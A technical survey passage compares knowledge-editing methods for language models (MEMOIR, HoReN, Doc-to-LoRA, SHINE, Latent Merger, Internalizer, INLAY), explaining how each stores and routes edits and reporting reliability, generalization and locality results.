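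MEMOIR computes the mask from the question. It averages the activation over the question's tokens and subtracts the average for 100 irrelevant prompts, since some entries are large for almost any text. It then marks the largest remaining entries and shuffles their positions the same way for every question. Two questions with similar activations have many of the same large entries, so their masks overlap, and the shuffle doesn't change how much. The shuffle moves the edit to columns that matter less, because writing to the columns with the strongest activations would affect many other questions.

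In a layer with eight entries, for example, each mask might keep three. If the edited question has its largest entries at positions 2, 5 and 7, and the shuffle moves these to 1, 4 and 8, the edit can change only those columns. A rephrasing with its largest entries at 2, 5 and 6 gets a mask that shares two of its three positions with the edit's mask, an overlap of 0.67. An unrelated question with its largest entries at 1, 3 and 7 shares only one, an overlap of 0.33.

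When MEMOIR answers a question, it finds the stored mask that overlaps most with the question's mask and compares that overlap with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, the rephrasing passes, so MEMOIR replaces its mask with the edit's, and the model reads exactly the columns that hold the edit. The unrelated question does not pass, so MEMOIR switches the side memory off. In an experiment without this matching step, generalization fell from 0.85 to 0.77 and locality from 1.00 to 0.68.

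The subsets of columns used for different edits must overlap heavily, although Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues describe them as distinct. Their side memory for LLaMA-3 has 14,336 columns and each edit uses 4,096 of them, so at most three edits could have separate columns. Two masks chosen at random would share 29% of their positions on average. Edits therefore still interfere with each other, but less than they would in an ordinary matrix. After 1,000 edits, accuracy on the first 100 was still close to 0.90.

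The table below compares methods on zsRE questions, using a Llama model with eight billion weights. Each cell gives reliability, generalization and locality. AlphaEdit changes the base weights. It computes an update much as MEMIT does, then removes the part that would affect a large sample of facts it is meant to preserve.

| Editor | 1,000 edits | 15,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 1.00 / 0.37 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.28 / 1.00 |
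| WISE | 0.66 / 0.64 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 0.41 / 1.00 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.84 / 0.77 / 0.56 | 0.02 / 0.02 / 0.00 |
| MEMOIR | 0.94 / 0.85 / 1.00 | 0.87 / 0.78 / 0.98 |

WISE loses more than half of its edits, while MEMOIR keeps most of its edits fifteen times further into the sequence. Both have a side memory of fixed size, so the difference probably comes from how they divide it. WISE consults a single merged side-memory matrix, in which every edit is active at once. MEMOIR activates only the matched edit's columns, so changes to other columns cannot affect the answer. MEMOIR must also store a mask for each edit, but a mask of 14,336 zeros and ones takes up less than 2 kilobytes.

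### HoReN: one small step towards the stored keys

HoReN returns to a codebook like GRACE's but compares activations differently. GRACE uses straight-line distance, which depends on both the direction and the length of an activation. Fang and colleagues argue that the direction carries the meaning of a question, while the length varies with details such as wording and the number of tokens. HoReN therefore scales every key and query to length one and compares them by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

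HoReN also moves the query before the comparison. The idea comes from Hopfield networks, models of memory in which a noisy input moves towards the stored pattern it most resembles. For each question, HoReN does the following:

1. It averages the activations over about the last 60% of the question's tokens and scales the result to length one. This is the query q.
2. It gives each stored key k_i a weight p_i proportional to exp(β · cosine(q, k_i)). The sharpness β controls how strongly the weights favour the closest key.
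3. It takes the weighted average of the keys and scales it to length one. This is the target t.
4. It moves the query part of the way to the target, to (1 − γ)q + γt, and scales the result to length one again. The damping γ sets how far the query moves.
5. If the moved query's cosine with its closest key is above a threshold, HoReN adds that entry's value to the layer's output at the last token. Otherwise the output stays as it was.

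In a two-dimensional example, suppose the codebook has keys at 0 and 60 degrees and the cosine threshold is 0.95, or about 18 degrees. A rephrasing of the first edit is at 20 degrees. Its cosine with that edit's key is 0.94, so without the move HoReN would reject it. Its cosine with the other key is 0.77. With a sharpness of 10, the two cosines give the keys weights of 0.85 and 0.15, and the weighted average points to 8 degrees. A damping of 0.5 moves the rephrasing halfway there, to 14 degrees, where its cosine with the first key is 0.97, so HoReN accepts it.

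An unrelated question at −60 degrees is far from both keys, but it is much closer to the one at 0 degrees, so that key gets almost all the weight.

| Query | At the start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 20°, cosine 0.94, refused | 14°, cosine 0.97, accepted | not needed |
| Unrelated question | −60°, cosine 0.50, refused | −30°, cosine 0.87, refused | −15°, cosine 0.97, accepted |

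After one step, the rephrased question gets the stored edit but the unrelated question does not. After a second step, both do.

Fang and colleagues prove that this pull affects every query. Their theorem covers the undamped version of the update, in which the query jumps straight to the weighted average of the keys. They define an energy

E(q) = ½‖q‖² − (1/β) · log Σ exp(β · q·k_i)

and show that each update lowers it by at least half the squared length of the move. Since the energy cannot fall forever, the moves shrink to nothing and the query settles at a fixed point. That point is itself a weighted average of stored keys, and at high sharpness it usually lies close to one of them. The proof makes no assumption about the question, so even one with no connection to any edit ends up among the keys.

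HoReN uses a damped update with rescaling, which the theorem doesn't cover, and Fang and colleagues list this gap as a limitation. Their measurements still show the same danger. Locality on zsRE was about 0.95 with two steps, about 0.6 with four, and close to 0.07 with eight or more. They chose a single step with a sharpness of 20 and a damping of 0.1, which is much gentler than in the example.

### What each change contributed

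Fang and colleagues tested HoReN's changes one at a time, with 1,000 edits to a Llama model. The three versions they compared all averaged activations over the last 60% of the tokens.

| Matching rule | Generalization |
|---|---|
| GRACE's straight-line distance | 0.07 |
| Cosine | 0.33 |
| Cosine, after one step towards the keys | 0.93 |

In the first row, reading many more tokens hardly helped, which suggests that GRACE's reliance on the last token is not the only reason for its failure. But the choice of tokens matters once the matching rule is better. HoReN's generalization was about 0.5 when it read only the last 10% of the tokens.

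The step's large contribution is surprising, given how little it moves a query. This model's cosine threshold is 0.85. With a damping of 0.1, a step straight towards a key raises a cosine of 0.82 to about 0.85. Even a step in the best possible direction could not raise a query to the threshold if it started below about 0.79. The rephrasings that the step helped must therefore have been only just short of the threshold. Fang and colleagues used the same threshold in all three versions, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain a plain cosine rule would have achieved with a threshold of 0.8.

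HoReN's rules for adding entries are simpler than GRACE's. If an edit matches an entry with the same answer, HoReN trains that entry's value further. If it matches no key, or matches an entry with a different answer, HoReN adds a new entry and leaves the existing ones unchanged. Unlike in GRACE, a later edit cannot shrink the region around an earlier one, because HoReN's entries have no individual radii.

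HoReN, like SERAC, has trouble with repeated corrections to the same question. Two edits with identically worded questions have identical keys, so they have the same cosine similarity to any new question, and the matching rule doesn't favour the newer answer. Fang and colleagues say that HoReN treats edits as independent, and leave conflicts over time to future work.

### From 1,000 edits to 50,000

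The main comparison uses zsRE and Llama 3.1 8B. UltraEdit, like AlphaEdit, changes the base weights. It computes each change in one step from the layer's activations and a gradient, both rescaled using running statistics from earlier edits. Each table cell again gives reliability, generalization and locality.

| Editor | 1,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 0.99 / 0.05 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.06 / 1.00 |
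| WISE | 0.62 / 0.59 / 0.99 | 0.37 / 0.36 / 0.98 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.97 / 0.92 / 0.74 | 0.21 / 0.17 / 0.02 |
| UltraEdit | 0.88 / 0.86 / 0.54 | 0.86 / 0.84 / 0.42 |
| HoReN | 0.99 / 0.93 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.92 / 0.96 |

At 1,000 edits, AlphaEdit matches HoReN on rephrasings, and on the older Llama 3 model it scores higher, at 0.92 against 0.84. But it lacks locality. It protects a fixed sample of facts that doesn't include later edits, and its locality on Llama 3.1 fell from 0.65 at 2,000 edits to 0.03 at 5,000. UltraEdit keeps its edits much better but changes more than half of the model's output on unrelated questions. WISE leaves unrelated answers alone but forgets most of its edits.

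Fang and colleagues continued the HoReN run to 50,000 edits. Reliability stayed above 0.99 and generalization above 0.91, while locality fell gradually to 0.89. Stable reliability is expected, since HoReN stores each edit separately and never retrains an old value for a different answer. As the codebook grows, however, more of the answers to unrelated questions change.

Fang and colleagues did not test MEMOIR, so these results do not show whether HoReN is better. On the same Llama 3 model at 1,000 edits, the two papers report almost equal generalization, 0.84 for HoReN and 0.85 for MEMOIR. But AlphaEdit scores 0.92 in one paper and 0.77 in the other, so their test conditions must differ too much for a close comparison.

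HoReN does less well when its codebook has to go in a different kind of layer. In GPT-OSS, a 20-billion-weight open model from OpenAI, Fang and colleagues attached the codebook to an attention layer, which combines information from different tokens, instead of a feed-forward layer. Generalization was 0.66 after 10,000 edits.

Side memories are also faster and, after enough edits, smaller. On the Llama 3.1 model, an answer took 100 milliseconds with HoReN or GRACE and 30 with WISE or AlphaEdit. WISE adds a fixed 59 million numbers, while HoReN's stored values add about 4 million per 1,000 edits. Counting only those values, Fang and colleagues find that HoReN becomes larger than WISE at 14,000 to 15,000 edits. They estimate that including the keys would roughly double HoReN's storage, which would lower that point to around 7,000 edits. *LadderEdit* (2026) describes the same choice between exact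 storage, which grows with every edit, and a fixed memory in which later edits compete with earlier ones.

### Unrelated questions about the same subject

The unrelated questions in zsRE are easy to tell apart from the edits because they typically come from a different set of questions, for example who gets the golden boot if there is a tie. WikiBigEdit, a set of edits built from the Wikidata knowledge base, is harder. Its out-of-scope questions have the same subject as an edited fact and a related relation, such as a question about the UK's deputy prime minister after an edit about its prime minister.

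| Edits | HoReN generalization | HoReN locality | AlphaEdit generalization | AlphaEdit locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| 3,000 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.17 |

HoReN is well ahead of AlphaEdit, but its locality after 1,000 edits is 0.65, compared with 0.99 on zsRE. Fang and colleagues measure locality as the share of answer tokens that stay the same, so about a third of the tokens in these answers changed.

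Fang and colleagues attribute the drop to the prompts, which are longer and less regular than zsRE's and often mention several entities or dates. That would explain the lower generalization, but shared wording is a likelier cause of the false matches. HoReN's query is an average over tokens, so two questions that name the same subject will have similar averages even if they ask different things. This is supported by one of the paper's experiments on zsRE, in which locality after 1,000 edits fell to between 0.74 and 0.84 when HoReN averaged over 80% or more of the tokens, because unrelated questions often began with the same words as edited ones.

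Locality falls to 0.68 by 500 edits and loses only five more points by 3,000, so most of the harm seems to come from the one or two entries closest to each question. A smaller codebook would not prevent this harm if it still contained the edit about the same subject as the question.

### Why a growing codebook threatens locality

For questions that are not close to any edit, the size of the codebook matters much more. Suppose each entry has a probability of 0.0001 of wrongly firing on an unrelated question, and suppose the entries are independent. The probability that at least one of n entries fires is then

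1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

| Entries | Chance that some entry fires |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99% |

An entry that wrongly matches only 0.01% of unrelated questions does well when tested alone, but 10,000 such entries would interfere with most unrelated questions. HoReN adds a value only for the best match, but this doesn't lower the chance of a false match, since a single entry above the threshold is enough. MEMOIR faces the same risk, because an unrelated question could overlap with any of the stored masks, and each edit adds another. WISE's router makes one comparison however many edits there are, which may partly explain why its locality barely changes as edits are added.

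Entries are not independent, which slows the loss of locality as edits accumulate. HoReN's locality on zsRE was about 0.99 after 1,000 edits. If errors were independent, that 1% loss would grow to nearly 10% at 10,000 edits and about 40% at 50,000, but the measured losses were 4% and 11%. Many entries probably cover overlapping regions, so a new one often adds few inputs to those that HoReN wrongly edits. The wrong entry may also sometimes leave the answer unchanged.

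The loss still grows with the codebook, while HoReN's threshold stays fixed for each model. Raising the threshold as entries accumulate would reduce false matches but exclude more rephrasings. If entries were independent, keeping the total risk of a false match at 1% with 50,000 entries would require each entry to match no more than one unrelated question in five million.

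## Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE: hypernetworks that write a removable adapter

Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE store a whole document at once, whereas HoReN and MEMOIR store facts one at a time and need a rule to match each question to a stored fact. Like MEND, Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE are hypernetworks, but they turn text into a LoRA adapter instead of turning a gradient into a change to the base weights. The base weights stay unchanged, so detaching the adapter restores the original model.

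### What a LoRA adapter adds to a matrix

Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, write the adapted matrix as

W′ = W + αBA

Here W is the frozen matrix, α is a learned scale for the layer, A has r rows and B has r columns. The number r is the adapter's rank. If a₁ to a_r are the rows of A and b₁ to b_r the columns of B, the adapter adds this to the layer's output for an input x:

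α · [b₁(a₁·x) + b₂(a₂·x) + … + b_r(a_r·x)]

Each term is a fixed direction, scaled by how much x overlaps with one row of A. MEND's weight change for a single token has the same form, but MEND adds its terms into W, while LoRA keeps them separate. An attached adapter can therefore affect the model's answer to an unrelated question in the same way as a MEND edit.

Most of the Doc-to-LoRA experiments used Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The last matrix in each of its feed-forward blocks has 2,304 rows and 9,216 columns, or about 21.2 million weights. A rank-8 adapter for that matrix has 8 × (2,304 + 9,216) = 92,160 numbers, about 0.4% as many. Doc-to-LoRA adapts only this matrix in each of the model's 26 layers, so an adapter for a short document has about 2.4 million numbers.

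### Doc-to-LoRA: imitating a model that can see the document

Doc-to-LoRA writes an adapter in three steps.

1. The frozen base model reads the document, and the hypernetwork takes the activation of every token at every layer.
2. For each layer, eight learned queries each assign weights to the tokens and take a weighted average of their activations. The result is eight lists of numbers, however long the document is.
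3. The hypernetwork turns each list into one row of A and one column of B.

The training method is context distillation. A teacher and a student answer the same question. The teacher is the base model with the document in its prompt, and the student is the same model with the adapter attached and no document. For a document c, a question x and an answer y, the loss is the KL divergence between the teacher's predictions and the student's:

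KL( p_base(y | x, c) ‖ p_adapted(y | x) )

Only the hypernetwork's 309 million weights change during training. Charakorn and colleagues used about 3.2 million texts, mostly educational web pages, and had a larger model write ten questions about each page. Matching the teacher's probabilities worked better than training on the answer text alone. Halfway through training, matching probabilities reached 82% of the score that the base model gets on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, with the passage in its prompt, while training on the answer text reached 76%.

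For a long document, Doc-to-LoRA writes a rank-8 adapter for each chunk and stacks them into one adapter whose rank is eight times the number of chunks. In a synthetic test, a version trained on texts of at most 256 tokens recalled a four-digit number hidden in filler nearly perfectly up to about 40,000 tokens, five times the base model's context window. On ordinary questions about three sets of real long documents, which are harder, Doc-to-LoRA reached about 86%, 54% and 48% of the score obtained with the document in the prompt.

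### SHINE: using the base model as the reader

*SHINE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts every weight matrix in each layer instead of one. A rank-8 adapter for its base model, Qwen3-8B, has 606,208 numbers per layer. To produce these, SHINE appends 148 learned memory tokens to the document and runs the base model on the whole sequence, with an extra trained LoRA that helps it summarize. Each memory token has an activation of 4,096 numbers at every layer, so together they provide 148 × 4,096 = 606,208 numbers per layer.

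A small Transformer then processes these activations, alternating between mixing information across layers and across memory tokens. SHINE cuts the resulting numbers for each layer into pieces of the right shape for A and B. In Doc-to-LoRA, the adapter for an early layer depends only on activations up to that layer, whereas SHINE's mixing across layers also lets later layers influence it, much as backpropagation does in ordinary training.

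SHINE trains in two stages, without imitating a teacher. It first trains on six billion tokens of text, learning to write adapters that let the base model reproduce a passage or complete one whose ending has been removed. It then trains on questions paired with correct answers.

On SQuAD, SHINE scored 63.6, while the base model scored 22.0 without the passage and 86.8 with it in the prompt. When Liu and colleagues added irrelevant passages around the original, bringing the total to about 2,000 tokens, SHINE fell to 37.5 and the prompted model only to 84.9. SHINE beat the prompted model on one set of questions that combine several passages (60.2 against 48.7), though its question-and-answer training may also have taught it the expected style of answer. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Encode Once, Answer Many* that a later generator, CLIK, outperforms earlier ones but still trails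 a model that reads the text.

### Seconds and gigabytes per document

The main advantage of these hypernetworks is speed. The table compares Doc-to-LoRA's results on long documents with those of ordinary context distillation, which trains a separate rank-8 adapter for each document by gradient descent.

| Method | Score relative to document in prompt | Time per document | Extra memory while writing |
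|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation on 25 generated questions | 0.75 | 465 s | 59.9 GB |
| Distillation on the test question itself | 0.90 | 40 s | 7.8 GB |
| Doc-to-LoRA, all layers at once | 0.86 | 0.2 s | 11.5 GB |
| Doc-to-LoRA, one layer at a time | 0.84 | 0.6 s | 3.8 GB |

The method in the second row isn't usable in practice and serves as an upper bound, because nobody knows in advance what a user will ask. Putting the document in the prompt requires no preparation, but it used about 1 GB of extra memory during each answer, compared with under 100 MB for an adapter.

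SHINE took 0.3 seconds per document to produce an adapter and scored 55.6, while fine-tuning a LoRA of the same rank took 29.3 seconds and scored 33.0. Generating the answers took 11.0 seconds with either adapter and 14.2 with the document in the prompt, so SHINE saves time overall from the first use. Putting the document in the prompt still gave the best score, 69.4.

These figures exclude training the hypernetwork, which the operator must do once for each base model. Doc-to-LoRA took 100,000 training steps on eight GPUs, and SHINE also used eight. That much training is hard to justify for a single correction, but it makes sense for an operator with thousands of documents.

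### New facts and contradicted facts

Whether this counts as editing depends on the document's content. The adapter only has to add information if the document describes a company the base model has no information about, but it has to override an answer already in the base weights if the document announces a new prime minister. Cheng, Shi and Li (2026) point out in *The Override Gap* that earlier evaluations had mostly measured recall, and they built a test that separates the two cases.

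Their test has 245 questions about invented entities and 194 about documents that contradict real facts. The contradicted facts range from light (the host of a future Olympics) to deep (the chemical formula of water). The test used the published Doc-to-LoRA hypernetwork for Gemma, and the table shows the percentage of answers that agreed with the document.

| Method | New facts | Light conflicts | Medium | Deep |
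|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doc-to-LoRA | 96.7 | 57.8 | 55.7 | 46.4 |
| Doc-to-LoRA, amplified | 95.5 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 60.9 |
| Doc-to-LoRA, amplified when the base model is confident | 97.1 | 78.1 | 83.6 | 71.0 |
| Document in the prompt | 97.6 | 71.9 | 65.6 | 63.8 |

Doc-to-LoRA adds new facts very well but often fails to replace existing ones. Its success rate declined from light to deep conflicts, but with only 60 to 70 questions per level, that could be chance. The decline was clearer when Cheng and colleagues sorted the questions by the probability the base model assigned to the original answer. Success fell from 68% in the lowest quarter to 16% in the highest.

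They explain this as a contest between two margins. Suppose the document says that the capital of the UK has moved to Birmingham. Before choosing a word, the model gives each candidate a raw score. Let Δ_prior be London's lead over Birmingham in the base model, and Δ_LoRA the amount by which the adapter shifts that gap towards Birmingham. The model prefers Birmingham only if

Δ_LoRA > Δ_prior

If London leads by 6 and the adapter shifts the difference by 4, London still wins by 2. The hypernetwork's training didn't include information about how large a lead it had to overcome, so nothing trained it to write a stronger adapter for London than for an obscure town. If the adapter already pushes in the right direction, multiplying it by 1.75 could raise the shift to 7, which is enough to overcome the lead.

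Cheng and colleagues report that the inequality matched the model's preference on all 194 questions, and call this the strongest test of their account. But the match was guaranteed, because they compute Δ_LoRA from the adapted model's final scores. The inequality therefore only restates that Birmingham's final score is higher than London's.

Amplification is much better evidence. Multiplying the adapter by 1.75 in the quarter of layers where it was largest raised success on deep conflicts from 46.4% to 60.9%, and a factor of 3 raised it to 76.8%. The adapters must already have contained the right answer, but at too low a strength. The version in the table's third row first runs the question through the base model and amplifies the adapter (by a factor of 2, in a third of the layers) only if the reply shows no uncertainty.

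The amplified adapter did better than a document in the prompt, but worse when the prompt also told Gemma to trust the document over its own knowledge. With that instruction, success on medium and deep conflicts was 99.2%, compared with 76.9% for the adapter. Mistral-7B followed the document 98.3% of the time without the instruction.

The amplified adapter was about as accurate as ROME, an established editor. On 40 edits to Mistral, the adapter got 31 right, ROME got 29, and Doc-to-LoRA without amplification got 17. Each edit took about half a second with the adapter and 45 to 60 seconds with ROME.

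The prompt can also override SHINE's adapters. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-based Continual Learning*, took 3,268 questions that Qwen3-8B answered correctly, then put one false answer in the adapter and a different one in the prompt. The model gave the prompt's answer in 57.1% of cases, the adapter's in 27.2% and its original answer in 8.8%. Swapping the two false answers barely changed these proportions, so the prompt's advantage comes from its position, not from the plausibility of the claims. A user who states the old fact in a message could therefore often undo the edit for that conversation.

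Zheng and colleagues found another problem with SHINE when an adapter held two facts of the same kind about different subjects. When a question started from the first fact and also needed a fact from the base model, SHINE named the first fact's object 48% of the time and the second fact's object 46%. The adapter had apparently stored the kind of fact without tying it firmly to its subject.

### What an attached adapter does to other questions

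Neither Doc-to-LoRA nor SHINE has a router, so an adapter written from a document about the prime minister stays active when the user asks about Messi.

To measure the effect, Charakorn and colleagues asked SQuAD questions after giving Doc-to-LoRA an irrelevant text. When the text was "You are a useful assistant", Doc-to-LoRA scored 0.096, while the base model with the same sentence in its prompt scored 0.201. When the text was a book chapter, the scores were 0.126 and 0.175. They suspect that the hypernetwork has learned to treat every question as being about the document, because every question in its training was. They suggest adding unrelated questions, which MEND's training includes to discourage this behavior.

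Cheng and colleagues found less damage on most of their tests. Gemma answered 14 of 15 simple factual questions correctly without an adapter and an average of 13.7 with an amplified one. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Gemma's accuracy fell from 31.5% to 28.0% with an ordinary adapter and to 20.2% with an amplified one, while Mistral's rose slightly. Amplifying an adapter enough to override conflicting knowledge in the model can evidently also worsen its side effects.

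Their remedy is a simple router, which attaches the adapter only if the question and the document share a content word of at least four letters. It brought TruthfulQA accuracy back to the base model's level and still attached the adapter for 66 of the 69 deep-conflict questions. But "Who is the UK PM?" has no word that long, so the router would send it to the base model, which would answer Theresa May. The router would also wrongly attach the adapter for a question about the deputy prime minister, because the question shares "prime" and "minister" with the document. Adding a list of 30 abbreviations and lowering the minimum to three letters fixed the missed matches on a set of 20 reworded questions. The false matches remain, and the tests of unrelated behaviour did not include such closely related questions.

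### Many documents, one adapter

An operator with a hundred documents has a hundred adapters. Choosing one for each question requires a router, and even a perfect router fails when the answer depends on two documents. Attaching all the adapters at once gives a combined rank of 800 and increases the total change to each layer.

In *Latent Merger*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) show why that growth is worse for generated adapters than for fine-tuned ones. They treated each adapter as one long list of numbers and measured the cosine between adapters for different passages. Fine-tuned adapters were almost at right angles, with average cosines below 0.03. The average was 0.14 for Doc-to-LoRA and 0.89 for SHINE, so most of each SHINE adapter is the same for every document.

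If N adapters have equal size and an average pairwise cosine of c, their sum is √(N + N(N−1)c) times as large as one adapter. For ten adapters, the sum is about 3.2 times as large when c is zero, 4.8 times for Doc-to-LoRA and 9.5 times for SHINE. Stacking adds the shared part ten times, although once would be enough.

Latent Merger combines the documents earlier. Both hypernetworks produce intermediate lists of numbers, called latents, before they write A and B. Latent Merger averages the documents' latents and adds a correction from a small trained Transformer. The hypernetwork's unchanged final stage then turns the result into a single adapter of the usual rank. Training used groups of two to five SQuAD passages and taught the merged adapter to match the answers that each passage's own adapter gives.

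The table shows F1 scores on SQuAD. Doc-to-LoRA scored 66.8 and SHINE scored 56.8 when each passage's own adapter was attached, which assumes a perfect router.

| Method | Doc-to-LoRA: 2 / 5 / 10 documents | SHINE: 2 / 5 / 10 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking | 30.9 / 22.9 / 0.6 | 12.2 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Averaging the weight changes, cut to rank 8 | 48.5 / 22.0 / 15.5 | 44.6 / 29.3 / 23.6 |
| Averaging the latents | 47.6 / 25.2 / 18.6 | 45.4 / 30.6 / 23.5 |
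| Latent Merger | 50.7 / 29.8 / 21.0 | 50.2 / 39.8 / 30.2 |

Stacking fails sooner with SHINE, which is consistent with the cosines. Size is only part of the difficulty. When Yang and colleagues scaled the stacked Doc-to-LoRA adapters back to the size of a single adapter, the score with ten documents was still only 20.0.

Latent Merger is the best method in the table, but it loses most of the information by the time it has merged ten documents. Qwen3-8B scored 22.0 on SQuAD in the SHINE experiments without seeing any passage, so a merged score of 30.2 is a small gain. The 21.0 for Doc-to-LoRA is probably no better than what Gemma would score with no document.

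Each of these questions also depends on only one passage. On questions that need two, Latent Merger trained on SQuAD answered 36% correctly, the same as plain averaging. Training it on two-passage questions, with a teacher that had both documents in its prompt, raised this to 42%. Yang and colleagues did not test documents that contradict each other, as happens when a newer document corrects an older one.

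Merging also makes it harder to remove a document, because its adapter no longer exists separately. The operator has to keep the latents or the texts and merge again without that document. In *vSFT*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) replace adapters instead of merging them while a software agent retries a failed task. They keep the most recent feedback as text, and the hypernetwork writes a new adapter from all of it each time. Within a task, the agent can therefore retain only what the hypernetwork can read and compress in one pass. They do merge the adapters from separate tasks to carry improvements over to new tasks.

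### One hypernetwork for several base models

A Doc-to-LoRA or SHINE hypernetwork works only with the base model it was trained on, and repeating that training for a very large model would take a lot of compute. *Internalizer* (Devine, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces the compute needed by making most of the hypernetwork independent of the base model. Thin entry layers convert a particular model's activations to a common size, a shared trunk does most of the processing, and thin exit layers convert the results into adapter weights of the right shape. The parts specific to one model make up at most about 10% of the hypernetwork.

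They trained the trunk on five models with one to three billion weights, then moved it to DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion. This took roughly three days on 64 GPUs. In a smaller trial with 64-token documents, a hypernetwork that kept the trunk frozen and trained only new entry and exit layers passed 90% accuracy, while one trained from scratch for the same number of steps stayed below 75%.

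Accuracy here is the share of a document's tokens that the model predicts correctly, given the true tokens before each one. On unseen documents of up to 4,096 tokens, DeepSeek averaged 84.9% with the adapter and 63.4% without. The gain nearly disappeared at 8,192 tokens, twice the length of the longest training document. At 16,384 tokens, accuracy was between 22% and 25%, far worse than with no adapter, so an operator would have to enforce the length limit.

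Devine and colleagues tested only this kind of reconstruction. They showed that a hypernetwork trained mostly on small models can write a document into a very large model, but they have not yet shown that the large model can answer questions from the adapter, or that the adapter can override a fact the model already knows.

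## INLAY: whether benchmarks test the decision that an edit applies

In August 2026, Singh argued that the usual benchmarks cannot measure how well a router decides whether an edit applies, because they contain only questions that an edit affects. Singh's evidence comes from INLAY, an editor built so that a program could try every possible routing decision and score the result.

### Raising one token's score

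INLAY keeps the base model frozen and stores each edit as a row in a table. Each row holds the tokens of the new answer and a key, which is an embedding of the edited question. A separate sentence encoder produces the embedding, so the keys, unlike GRACE's, remain valid if the operator replaces the base model.

For a new question, INLAY finds the most similar key and applies three checks. The key's similarity must be above a threshold, it must exceed that of the next most similar key by some margin, and the question must concern the same relation as the edit, not just the same subject. If any check fails, the output is exactly the base model's.

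If the checks pass, INLAY makes the model produce the stored answer token by token. At each step, INLAY adds a bias b to the model's raw score for the next stored token t and leaves all other scores alone:

z′_t = z_t + b

If "Theresa" scores 9 and "Boris" scores 4, adding a bias of 6 to "Boris" raises its score to 10, so "Boris" wins. At the next step, INLAY does the same for "Johnson".

The bias comes after the model's last layer, so no later layer can combine the stored answer with other knowledge. If "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" passed the checks, INLAY would answer "Boris Johnson".

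Adding a row requires no gradient and takes 5 to 15 milliseconds, which Singh puts at about 1,600 times faster than gradient-based editing. The appendix reports a smaller speedup for GPT-2 XL on zsRE, where an INLAY edit took 0.34 seconds and a ROME edit took 3.78, making INLAY about 11 times faster.

An operator can remove an edit by deleting its row. This is cleaner than in GRACE because each row holds only one edit. Singh suggests that this could help operators meet legal duties to remove personal data. But anyone who gains access to the table can add a false fact just as quickly, and may leave no trace unless the operator logs every change.

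### Every possible action on 1,689 questions

Singh took the questions from *AKEW* (2024), a benchmark that presents each edit in three forms: a single structured fact, a passage of text, and facts that a program extracted from the passage. The questions came from the datasets CounterFact, WikiUpdate (real changes to facts) and MQuAKE-CF (questions that need several facts).

For each question, the program tried reciting the stored answer, answering from retrieved text, and abstaining, which leaves the question to the base model. Singh then compared an oracle, which always chose an action that worked if there was one, with a fixed policy that never abstained. The fixed policy recited the stored answer where the format allowed it and otherwise answered from the retrieved text.

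| Dataset | Structured fact | Passage | Extracted facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 1.000 | 0.904 | 0.840 |
| WikiUpdate | 0.996 | 0.428 | 0.480 |
| MQuAKE-CF | 1.000 | 0.810 | 0.857 |

The table gives one number per cell because the two policies scored the same in all nine cells. Both were right on 78.74% of all the questions, so no router could have beaten the fixed policy. Abstaining worked on 19 of the 1,689 questions, and another action also worked on each of those.

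The choice of questions explains this result. Each question asks for an answer that an edit has just changed, so the base model's answer is nearly always wrong, and a router that declines to apply the edit can only lose points.

On MQuAKE-CF, INLAY's fixed checks lowered accuracy by up to 15.9 points. Singh trained a more elaborate router on the other two datasets, and it gained 15.9 points in two of the MQuAKE-CF cells. The router had mostly learned to stop rejecting edits, which the fixed policy does without training, but Singh at first thought it was making better decisions question by question.

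Singh repeated the experiment after deleting the relevant edit for a random half of the questions, to create cases where abstaining should be the best action. The oracle now beat the fixed policy by 4.2 points overall and by 7.9 points on the questions with missing edits. Abstaining was the only successful action on 52 questions. Singh acknowledges that these cases are artificial, and they don't show how often a router would need to abstain in real use.

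### Where WISE and retrieval did better

Singh's conclusion that current benchmarks cannot test routing is too broad. It holds for the questions in the experiment, all of which test whether an edit worked. But CounterFact also has prompts about neighbouring subjects, such as the one about Robert Millikan after an edit to Pierre Curie, and for these the right decision is not to apply the edit.

Singh reports scores on such prompts in an appendix. The table shows results for the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on CounterFact, with one edit at a time in INLAY's memory.

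| Editor | Exact question | Rephrasing | Neighbouring subjects | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WISE | 1.000 | 0.855 | 1.000 | 0.947 |
| INLAY | 1.000 | 0.878 | 0.823 | 0.894 |

INLAY did better than WISE on rephrasings but lost overall because it interfered with neighbouring subjects. If its router had rejected all prompts about neighbouring subjects and still matched the same rephrasings, its harmonic mean would have been 0.956, higher than WISE's. The decision about whether an edit applies therefore determined which editor won, even though it supposedly cannot affect the score. On GPT-J, INLAY won by 0.893 to 0.703 because WISE handled only 44% of rephrasings.

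RippleEdit also contains questions whose answers an edit should not change, and these are harder because they concern the edited subject. Singh tested 100 edits. The table lists correct answers about an edit's consequences separately from correct answers about unaffected facts.

| Method | GPT-J: consequences | GPT-J: unaffected facts | Qwen2.5: consequences | Qwen2.5: unaffected facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
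| No edit | 0.026 | 0.170 | 0.043 | 0.372 |
| Edit retrieved into the prompt | 0.457 | 0.276 | 0.453 | 0.408 |
| WISE | 0.477 | 0.073 | 0.051 | 0.325 |
| INLAY | 0.313 | 0.051 | 0.346 | 0.170 |

Retrieval had the best combined score on both models (0.396 and 0.438, against INLAY's 0.225 and 0.287). INLAY cut Qwen's accuracy on unaffected facts from 37% to 17%, because it often repeated the edit in reply to any question about the same subject.

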